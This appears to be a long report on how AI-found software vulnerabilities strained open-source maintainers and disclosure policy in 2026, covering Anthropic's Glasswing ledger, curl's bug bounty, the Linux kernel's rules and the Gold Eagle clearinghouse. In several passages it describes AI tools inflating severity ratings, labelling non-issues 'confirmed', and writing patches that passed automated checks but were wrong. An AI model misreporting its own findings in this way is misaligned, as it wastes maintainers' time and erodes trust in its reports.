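Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Some delay was to be expected because many reports were recent. But the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had all passed the 90-day deadline by late August. Even if every patch in the November column had fixed one of those flaws, more than 900 would still have been open.

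The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others decide a bug isn't worth fixing. The model found flaws faster than people could check the reports and write patches.

A "confirmed" bug is one that an outside firm has judged to be real, and the count includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will never fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger when the programme was nearly five months old. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his comparison.

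The firms that Anthropic hired agree with Claude more often than maintainers do. By November, the firms had given exactly the same rating as Claude to 88% of the 1,868 findings in the comparison. They agreed less often about critical ratings, which attract the most attention. Claude had called 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed about 170 of them.

Garrity also noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed, and that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches. The company has since acknowledged that many of the reported findings were duplicates, which caused three of its totals to fall between October and November.

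In June, Schneier objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Outsiders can check more now, because in November the dashboard listed identifiers for flaws in OpenSSL, the Linux kernel, PostgreSQL and many other projects. One of the listed flaws, in the wolfSSL encryption library, let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to confirm that it has reached the right bank. The 629 patches are the best measure of what the open-source scan has achieved, because someone with no stake in Anthropic's success had to accept each one.

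### A model of the head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a head start helps. In its game, an AI laboratory first chooses how many weeks a defender will have a new model before an attacker gets it. The laboratory can choose zero weeks, which is an ordinary public release, or withhold the model from both. The defender and attacker then compete over one or more flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week.

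The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch gradually, and all of them are protected after nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then do damage until the last user has updated. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out how to exploit the flaw.

Each attempt at a step has a fixed chance of success that depends on the model. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has a 26% chance each week of finishing an exploit, so that step takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.8, weeks. The following times are the sums of the average waits for a single flaw, without the attacker's shortcut through the patch.

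| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, the patch arrives three weeks sooner but the exploit arrives more than four weeks sooner, so the defender ends up further behind. When only the defender gets it, the patch comes first. Landolt and colleagues say that the gap between the two sides matters and the shared level does not.

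Their full calculation, which models two flaws, gives a similar result. As both sides advance together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34) and the defender's losses barely change (from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is a week of damage from one fully exposed flaw). If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, losses fall to about 9.5. Withholding the model from everybody doesn't help either, because it gives defenders no lead over attackers.

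The laboratory also loses money while it waits. Landolt and colleagues set this loss at 0.05 a week on the same scale and find that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. They caution that their model can't give a precise duration.

They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but by their own numbers this seems to be only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same addition gives 34.7 weeks for the patch and 39.3 for the exploit, so the defender would usually ship first. The attacker pulls ahead only because later models improved faster at writing exploits than at writing patches. If a future model reversed that trend, a public release might help defenders on its own.

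The success rates are also uncertain, because nobody measured them. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each told to play a different kind of security expert, estimated them from benchmark results. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random within the panel's range of disagreement, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. The result therefore mostly holds despite the panel's disagreement, but the five experts were the same model and could share a mistake.

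Some of the game's simplifications favour the defender, who can see how far the attacker has got. Others overstate the harm, since the attacker cares only about damage, not cost. The game also includes at most three software flaws, so it leaves out the queue of thousands that has slowed Glasswing down.

The game's most important simplification, when applied to Glasswing, is that it has one defender and one laboratory. All defenders in the game get the model on the first day, whereas about 50 organisations did under Glasswing, and everyone else had to defend themselves with the same older models as the attackers. The game also has no second laboratory that can end the head start by releasing a comparable model.

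### Who is left outside

Critics mainly object to that division. Hospitals that run old software and volunteers who maintain small code libraries were not among the launch partners, though maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Several partners sell security products and can use what they learn early to improve them. Price would also become a barrier once the credits ran out. The objection would be even stronger against a company that sold early fixes to subscribers, because people who could not pay would get the patch at the same time as attackers.

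Supporters of early access reply that the moment a fix becomes public has become very dangerous. Landolt and colleagues estimate that turning a patch into an exploit now takes hours instead of days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the identifiers of known flaws and of the code changes that fixed them, and it wrote exploits without further help. One exploit for the Linux kernel took less than a day and cost under $2,000. If attackers can turn a public fix into an exploit that quickly, it makes sense for the operators of the most important systems to install it first.

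The earlier worked example shows what each side has right. Suppose members run 3,000 of the 10,000 servers and install the patch before anyone publishes it. This avoids about 130,000 server-days of exposure. Suppose also that preparing the members delays publication by 30 days, and that attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw in that time. The other 7,000 servers then have about 11,000 extra server-days of exposure. Total exposure falls a great deal, but members get all the benefit and outsiders take on all the added risk.

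Glasswing partly addresses this by sending findings to the maintainers of open-source software, whose patches are free to everybody. A library that Anthropic has scanned becomes safer for the hospital as well as the bank, provided the hospital installs the update. This approach helps less with commercial products, whose makers had to be in the programme to use the model on their private code.

OpenAI also restricts access, giving GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders through its Daybreak programme. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the findings by 25 October, about twice the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched. The comparison is rough because the two programmes count differently and cover different projects, but it fits the view that maintainers are shorter of people than of reports.

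The Linux Foundation has tried pooling the response to security flaws rather than access to the model. On 25 June it launched Akrites, a shared security team for critical open-source projects, with about 20 founding members including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Red Hat, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Akrites offers projects a single process for coordinated disclosure. Whether it satisfies the critics will depend on who hears about a flaw before the patch is public, since a pool of large companies could create the same divide between members and outsiders.

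### When similar models became widely available

The head start lasted months. On 21 August, 136 days after the launch, Anthropic offered a successor model, Mythos 5, through its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, with looser filters for security professionals who qualify. Glasswing's members moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

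Other companies' models had been catching up, as Forescout's tests and Tenzai's contest win with open-weight models showed. No single laboratory could have kept attackers a generation behind for the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend.

Nobody appears to have measured how many attacks the head start prevented. Anthropic's dashboard tracks repairs, and partners don't publish the attacks they avoided. On 2 November, about 4,450 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known patch, and thousands of other possible flaws were still unchecked. Anyone with a comparable model can now search the same code.

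Garrity counted 18 flaws that other people had found and patched before Anthropic reported them, equal to about 9% of the findings then marked as fixed. The count covers only people who repaired the code, so it leaves out any attackers who found the same flaws.

The October tiers replace a temporary head start with a lasting difference in access between verified professionals and other customers. Anthropic can maintain that difference as long as its filters work and its checks keep impostors out, but neither restricts an attacker who uses another company's open-weight model.

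## Open-source maintainers and the flood of AI-written reports

Anthropic paid security firms to check what its models found. Most people who receive AI-written reports have nobody to check them on their behalf. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He publishes nearly every report the team receives, including the mistaken ones, after the team has dealt with it.

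### How curl ended its bounty

For several years curl paid for valid reports through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties. A little over 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg. By early May the project had received 32 reports that year, of which two were genuine and six were "AI slop", meaning unchecked text from a language model. Stenberg suspected some of the others were too.

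A bogus report takes time to reject because it looks like a real one. It may describe a memory error in a particular function, and somebody has to trace the code to discover that the function checks its input properly. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. That is at least 1.5 to 2 hours of work per report. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid, so the team spent 30 to 40 hours or more checking reports for each real flaw it found.

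In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the payments would stop at the end of the month. He told the Swedish electronics news site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the team had to slow the flood "in order not to drown" and hoped to remove some of the incentive to send nonsense. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project wrote that bounties give people strong reasons to "make up" problems in bad faith. Joshua Rogers, well known for finding bugs with AI, supported the decision.

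The team also moved its reporting form to GitHub, which hosts curl's code, and soon regretted it. GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports to the team, and the team couldn't turn this off. GitHub also didn't allow publishing reports the team had rejected. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without offering rewards.

### Better reports and more work

The number of reports had dropped substantially by then, but the team had stopped paying for reports and changed platforms at almost the same time, so nobody can say which change caused the drop. By April, though, the project was receiving reports at a little over twice the 2025 rate, and they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every reporter now used AI. According to a summary of the post, the share of reports that were confirmed was back to about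 15 or 16%. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when somebody asked what he had done to improve the quality.

If he is right, closing the bounty had less effect than it seemed to. It may have discouraged people who were guessing, but better models would probably have raised the quality anyway, and plenty of people were willing to send reports without being paid. The recovery is also evidence against another explanation Stenberg had considered for the bad year, that bounty hunters had already found the easy bugs.

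Valid reports take more work than false ones, which are finished once somebody rejects them. For each valid report, the team has to write a patch, work out which version introduced the mistake, agree on the severity with the reporter and write an advisory. On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, about as many as it used to get in two months in 2024, according to Stenberg. By late May it was averaging more than one a day. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

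By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for the year. In April he had expected close to 50. Nearly all were minor, and he estimated that 67 of them would still have occurred if curl were written in Rust, which would rule out a common class of memory errors.

Maintainers of Firefox, Git, Python, Wireshark, the Linux kernel and about two dozen other projects reported the same trend when Stenberg asked on social media, though he calls the poll unscientific.

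### Who pays for a report

An AI-written vulnerability report can take far less time to produce than to check. Suppose a bounty pays $500, an AI agent writes a report in ten minutes of the finder's time, and one report in twenty is valid. The finder earns an average of $150 an hour, while a team like curl's spends at least 30 hours checking the twenty reports. If only one report in forty were valid, the finder would still earn $75 an hour, so finders have little reason to check their reports carefully before submitting them.

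Closing a bounty removes the $25 but leaves the other rewards. A finder is still named in a public advisory and gets a CVE identifier to show an employer, and a company that sells a scanning tool gets publicity. Most people who write to curl have never done so before, and many use pseudonyms, so they have no reputation to lose by sending bad reports. In 2025, before the reports improved, Stenberg said the real trouble was that a report takes little effort to submit and a lot to dismiss.

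The imbalance also explains why maintainers worry about reports that are correct but trivial. AI models often find combinations of options that make curl misbehave but that no real user would choose. Stenberg argues that assigning a CVE identifier to such a bug protects nobody and makes security teams around the world install an update. But the project cannot ignore these reports, because a reporter can appeal. One appealed in February 2026 over a bug that required a host name beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times before agreeing, on 24 June, that the bug needed no identifier.

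### The argument on the oss-security list

On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley, who helps coordinate vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a message to oss-security, a public mailing list on flaws in open-source software, he said he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a public chatbot to help fix a secret flaw might be passing it on.

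Jacob Bachmeyer, another subscriber, and Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, agreed that people should treat AI-found flaws as already public. Tarreau, who had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, argued that they now work against security because, while the maintainers wait, users stay exposed to anybody lucky enough to find the same problem. He didn't think the need for an expensive model offered much protection, since a determined attacker can run a small one several times and steer it. He himself merged the fix, left unneeded details out of the description and released quickly.

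The next day Stanley added reasons unrelated to attackers. His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but the teams were managing so many secret reports that they broke embargoes by accident, sometimes before Linux distributions had received enough warning. A public report could also bring in help from the whole community.

Whether to fix a flaw in public depends on how much faster public work is and how likely attackers are to know about the flaw already. Suppose a fix takes D days in secret and d days in public, where d is smaller because more people can help, and the chance that attackers already know is q. Working in public exposes every user for d days. Working in secret exposes them for D days only if attackers already know, so the expected exposure is q × D days. Public work is therefore better when d is less than q × D. If the fix takes 30 days in secret and seven in public, public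 work is better when q is above about 23%. If public work is no faster, it is never better.

The disagreement on the list was therefore about how likely others are to find the same flaw and how much sooner flaws get fixed without embargoes, neither of which anyone has measured well. Greg Dahlman wrote that whether others will find a flaw depends on what it cost to find. A flaw found with a small model on a desktop computer is very different from one that Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars to discover. He also denied that dropping embargoes gets flaws fixed sooner, since it turns every report into an emergency and makes maintainers switch tasks more often. On the training worry, he noted that the lists' embargoes last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model. Some of Stanley's colleagues put the delay at about six months.

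The sharpest opposition came in May from somebody writing from the sales address of a company called ROI AI, who said that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. The company had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports, and nobody had called any of them duplicates. It would not have reported one serious flaw if the writer had known that the project would make it public. Bachmeyer answered that keeping a report secret takes time and can delay the patch, and that a duplicate report is a reason to drop the embargo and patch quickly. He also came to suspect that he was arguing with a marketing bot. The threat to stop reporting is still worth taking seriously, because a finder who dislikes a project's rules can publish an exploit or sell it.

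Stanley took a middle position. He would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public AI services while one was in effect.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, went further. On 3 May Tarreau proposed new documentation to distinguish security bugs from ordinary ones. Three days later Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that any security bug found by AI should count as public, in an exchange preserved in *Documentation* (2026). The rule arrived with kernel version 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

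The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public. It bases this on the security team's experience that several researchers report such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The team hasn't published a count, but its firsthand account is better evidence about AI-found flaws than the pre-AI rediscovery rates, which came from slower methods.

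One important exception to the rule is that reporters must not publish the reproducer, the file or script that triggers the bug. They say that one exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately. This keeps the most directly useful part of the report away from unskilled attackers, though an attacker with a good AI agent could often rebuild it from the description. Anyone unsure whether an issue is a security bug should still report it privately.

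A reporter who wants secrecy could leave out any mention of the AI. Since most researchers now use some AI, a strict reading would also end embargoes for most of the reports the kernel team receives. For bugs that remain secret, the team will delay a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only so that distributors can test and roll it out. The maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, software that runs much of the internet's naming system, appear to have reached similar conclusions, according to links that Coopersmith posted to the list.

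### When users install patches slowly

Speeding up the fix helps people who install it. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose staff wanted the curl team to update an outdated copy of curl's library that their scanner had found in a Windows system folder. Stenberg had to refuse because thousands of Windows programs include their own copy, and only the maker of the program that installed this one could safely replace it. The company would have to find out which program that was, then wait for its maker to replace the copy.

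Users like these go months without the fix. Attackers learn about the flaw as soon as a report is public, so the time a project saves by working in the open matters much less to the power company than to somebody whose phone updates overnight. But an embargo of 14 or 90 days also ends long before such a company has installed the fix. It helps mainly if somebody uses the time, for example if the program's maker gets the patch early and ships it on the day of the announcement. Tarreau's sparse descriptions might help users who install patches slowly a little, but they come close to the silent fixes that CISA and its partners warn against, and AI agents can read the patch anyway.

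curl's own solution depends on severity. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg says that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than high. He concedes that the change gives attackers a longer window, and that the project did it to survive.

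The team merges the fix as soon as it works, but users have to wait for the next release, and curl normally releases every eight weeks. In the earlier example with 10,000 servers, a flaw that became public just after one release would cause 560,000 server-days of exposure before the next, more than the 433,000 that follow a patch. The policy is defensible only because minor flaws in curl are so hard to exploit that few attackers would try.

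The curl team still embargoes serious flaws, and one reported on 15 September shows why. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it after the company's scanning service found that a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The flaw was among the worst in curl for a long time. The team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and told Linux distributions and paying customers in advance. It published the details with the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report, and they do not appear to have leaked before then. Under the kernel's rule, the team would have treated the flaw as public from the first day. curl's disclosure policy gives distributions at most seven days' notice because their own mailing list does not accept longer embargoes.

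### Requiring a patch and a test

The kernel's developers and Stenberg both ask people who report flaws to do more of the work. A good report starts with a few sentences that a human wrote, lists the affected versions and includes a reproducer that the team can run. The reproducer proves the flaw and later becomes a test in the project. The kernel's developers also want a proposed fix that the reporter has tested, and warn that they may ignore reports that fall short. Stenberg thinks a patch that is 80% right still saves time.

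A reproducer is a better filter than a patch because it either works or it doesn't, while judging a patch is harder. On the oss-security list, Brian May recalled a change that Debian, a Linux distribution, made to its copy of the OpenSSL encryption library in 2006. It looked harmless but turned out to be a serious security problem. Similarly, many of the patches that Claude Code wrote for flaws from the DARPA contest passed every automatic check but were wrong.

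Neither requirement would stop trivial reports. In early November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can join, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with reproducers and often patches. The curl team agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Maintainers still had to write most of the fixes. Stenberg said the reports were high in quality but described bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he is considering whether to stay in the scheme. He adds that the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

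### Letting the finder's AI sort the reports

AI could also check the reports before a person reads them. On the list, Jeffrey Walton quoted Anthropic's advice to use models to judge severity and remove duplicates, and added that a project would need a very thorough set of tests before relying on the models. Bachmeyer objected that a filter might discard a real report, leaving the flaw unfixed, and that a model may not recognise flaws it has made up.

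Three AI scans of curl in 2026 give some idea of how well finders' tools sort their own results.

| Scan | Issues reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The middle row is not fully comparable, because the 22 issues Stenberg mentions varied in severity and the engineer may not have called them all vulnerabilities. Mythos had labelled all five of its findings "confirmed", but three of them described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. A finder could easily have caught those three by having the model read the documentation. The kernel's developers now ask reporters to have their models read the kernel's description of what attackers can and can't be expected to do.

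The tools do seem good at excluding nonsense, but their severity ratings are less reliable, and companies that sell the tools have little reason to rate their own finds lower. Projects could penalize finders for inflated ratings, for instance by accepting only a few open reports at a time from anyone whose last ones turned out to be trivial, though pseudonyms would make this hard to enforce.

### Paying maintainers

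Stenberg would most like the companies that use curl to pay for more developers. He unintentionally tested their interest in July, when the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest. Customers with paid support contracts kept full service, so worried companies had an obvious reason to sign up, but none did. He concluded that they weren't worried. They may also have assumed, probably correctly, that the team would fix anything serious anyway.

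The pause went well. CVE rules require an authority such as curl to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case arose. The maintainers returned rested, though Stenberg couldn't yet tell whether attackers had taken advantage of the month. He has also admitted to envying projects that shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them got money for full-time staff afterwards.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies should pay for the health of projects as well as for finding their flaws. *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) cites the small share of flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had patched by June as evidence that repair is the bottleneck. It also points to attacks that searching the code for flaws would not have prevented. The Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 and the Miasma attack of June 2026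 spread malicious packages by targeting the accounts and systems that maintainers use to publish their software.

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to help maintainers deal with the reports. The council welcomes the grants. If a maintainer costs $150,000 a year, they would pay for about 83 people for one year. By June, Anthropic alone had reported flaws in 281 projects.

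There is less evidence that money makes projects safer. The council recommends building on Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool that checks things like how a project signs its releases and whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation, partly so that researchers can find out what effect funding has. The better results of Patch the Planet, where paid engineers help write the fixes, are only a rough hint that funding helps. Even with funding, it takes time for people to learn a thirty-year-old codebase.

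Handling reports seems to cost little compared with finding the flaws. If maintainers spent ten hours, at $100 an hour, on each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, the total would be about $5.1 million, while Anthropic offered Glasswing's members $100 million in model credits. A flat grant to each project would be safer than a payment for each report, which would give maintainers a reason to accept trivial reports.

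## Gold Eagle: a federal clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

Most open-source projects sort through AI-written vulnerability reports on their own, and people who scan a program with AI often don't know who else has scanned it. In 2026 the US government tried to bring some of this work together in a clearinghouse, a body that collects vulnerability reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to people who can fix the flaws. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July. The government has published very little about what Gold Eagle has done since.

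### What the president ordered

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in section 2 of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. Most of the section gives agencies 30 days to improve defences. CISA, for example, had to issue directives on protecting civilian government systems and help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The White House budget office had to check whether any existing grants could go to people developing AI that finds flaws. The order mentions no grants for fixing flaws, although maintainers complain mostly about the work that comes after discovery.

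Section 2(d) of the order required the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity) and the heads of the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose to take part. The clearinghouse has to find and confirm flaws, coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate searches of the same software, decide which flaws to fix first, and help get patches to users. Trump promised no new money, and the text on the White House website makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

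Gold Eagle opened on 14 July, 12 days late. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws, using "existing authorities and resources". It gave no figures and named no partners, though Anthropic has said it will take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, and the Defense Department and CISA support it. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a senior official as saying that engineers from industry and government would rank and fix flaws together. Closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help find them. The government may therefore find flaws itself, which raises the separate question of whether it can keep any for its own use.

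Reporting flaws to Gold Eagle is voluntary, and it cannot order anyone to fix them. CISA's directives bind only civilian federal agencies. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that even these agencies were missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. The catalogue has more than 1,600 entries.

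### How a report travels

Reports reach Gold Eagle through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs. Suppose three strangers point AI agents at the image library from the earlier example, and all three find that it doesn't check the length of a picture's title. One person submits a picture that crashes the library, another describes the faulty function, and the third sends a patch.

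Anyone can submit a report. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that reporters can stay anonymous or leave contact details so they can join the discussion with the software's maker and other researchers.

The software then has to recognise that the three reports describe one flaw, although they may be worded very differently. The government hasn't explained how the software does this. One reliable method is to apply the patch and see whether the picture still crashes the library, much as the organisers of DARPA's contest tested patches against every team's crashing inputs. Treating two flaws as one does more harm than missing a duplicate, because the maintainers may fix the first flaw and never hear about the second, whereas a missed duplicate only wastes their time.

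Validation comes next. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. The experience of curl's maintainers supports him on invented flaws, though they still spend a lot of time on reports that are correct but unimportant.

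That makes ranking the more useful step. The government may be able to help with it, since it knows more than most maintainers about which industries criminals and foreign hackers are trying to break into. Leaving the ranking to a model alone would be risky, because Claude rated far more flaws high or critical than maintainers did in Garrity's comparison. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt told Infosecurity Magazine that defenders need to see how the models rank severity and who takes part before deciding how much weight to give the results.

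Reports that meet the standard for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CERT/CC's staff can then arrange the disclosure with the library's maintainers. The companies that build the library into browsers, phones and hospital systems also need to know, and informing them can be harder than finding the flaw. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging library used in many commercial products. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that CISA and industry spent months finding the affected software because few makers had documented which open-source code they used.

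In July, officials were still building a system to distribute findings without leaks to the people who need them. They don't appear to have announced that it is finished.

Accounts of the order of these steps differ. According to Steptoe, reports go from VINCE to Gold Eagle for sorting, but according to CISA's August fact sheet, Gold Eagle sorts them first and opens cases in VINCE. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use AI to rank reports before passing them to CERT/CC. CISA's version is probably the best guide, since CISA helps run the clearinghouse. None of these accounts tells someone reporting a flaw how many agencies and companies will see it before it is patched.

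### What CERT/CC already did

VINCE was in use before Gold Eagle existed, though some launch coverage called it a new platform. In 2025, CISA was already directing people to VINCE for help with disclosure, and CERT/CC had been mediating between finders and software makers for decades.

| Task | Before July 2026 | What Gold Eagle adds |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Anyone could report through VINCE | A further channel, built for large numbers of AI-written reports |
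| Removing duplicates and checking reports | CERT/CC, with the software's maker | Software that does the first sorting |
| Negotiating disclosure | CERT/CC, through VINCE | Nothing announced |
| Ranking | CERT/CC and makers; CISA's catalogue for flaws already under attack | AI ranking, and a promise of advice from government and industry engineers |
| Coordinating who scans what | Informal arrangements, if any | A stated aim, with no published method |
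| Getting patches to operators | Makers' updates, and advisories from CISA and CERT/CC | A distribution system that officials were still building in July |

Coordinating scans is the most novel of these tasks, and perhaps the hardest. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent." Researchers outside the clearinghouse will scan whatever they like and report straight to maintainers. She thinks it more realistic for the government to stop its own agencies from scanning the same things.

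Scanning the same software again can also be useful. Three AI scans of curl in 2026 each found at least one confirmed vulnerability. Since different tools and instructions find different flaws, a clearinghouse that sends every team to unscanned software might miss flaws in important programs that one team has already checked. It would do better to share the results of earlier scans, so that the next team can skip the known flaws and look for others.

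### Volumes, staff and money

The government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates, how many flaws it has helped to patch, or how many people work on it. There is no public budget either. The Software Engineering Institute has a large Defense Department contract, but the total doesn't show how much of it pays for people who handle reports.

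The clearinghouse's success may depend on staffing. Moussouris says CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that submissions could wait weeks or months as a result.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If Gold Eagle gets 1,000 reports a month and an analyst spends five hours on each, the work takes 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time analysts. (Anthropic alone reported about 650 a month to open-source projects between late May and early November.) If the software correctly discards 60% of the reports, the other 400 need 12 or 13 analysts. With only ten, the backlog would grow by 80 reports a month, and after six months a new report would wait about six weeks for attention.

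So the sorting software could be very valuable, but a small shortage of people would still build up into a long delay. During that delay, it would be better for an AI company to send its own reports straight to the maintainers.

Moussouris wants the Treasury to record a baseline now and publish its successes, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Monthly counts of reports, duplicates and patches would be enough to start with. Outsiders have used similar totals on Anthropic's dashboard to criticise the company, which may be one reason the government is reluctant to publish.

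### The sceptics and the government's answers

By August, a month after the launch, several security experts doubted that the country needed Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. The Linux Foundation had a shared security team called Akrites, IBM and Red Hat had launched a project called Lightwell, and Chainguard had launched Athena with partners that include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, asked why the government had not put more money into the existing structures instead.

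CISA replied in its fact sheet that Gold Eagle would supplement private and community work, not replace it. That answer is fair but incomplete. As Lorenc expects, most finders will still write first to the people who maintain the software, and will turn to the government when a flaw needs national coordination. He told Cybersecurity Dive that he and others who run private schemes hope to cooperate with the clearinghouse. Chainguard runs its own scheme, so he has an interest in how the work is divided. But nobody has published rules on which scheme handles a flaw that reaches two of them, so a volunteer will have more work than before if Akrites and Gold Eagle both contact them about the same bug.

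Stamos's other objection concerns CISA, which Congress had tasked with warning operators about vulnerabilities. He argues that the Trump administration should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships instead of recreating the system elsewhere. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Trump had hollowed out CISA, ended an important way for it to collaborate with industry and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. CISA says that it helps to run Gold Eagle, but that does not show that it has enough staff. Weakening CISA matters most when operators have to act on warnings, because a local water company is more likely to act on one from someone it already deals with.

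Critics also asked who was in charge. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations, although the Treasury manages the programme as a whole. Choosing the Treasury makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* interprets the Treasury's public statements as a sign that financial institutions will get attention first. But Moussouris pointed out that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers have spent decades building with CERT/CC, not the Treasury. Keeping VINCE and CERT/CC at the centre of the system partly addresses her concern, because a researcher may never have to deal with the Treasury directly.

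Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, has lost his job, and Kirsten Davies, formerly head of cybersecurity at Unilever, has replaced him, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

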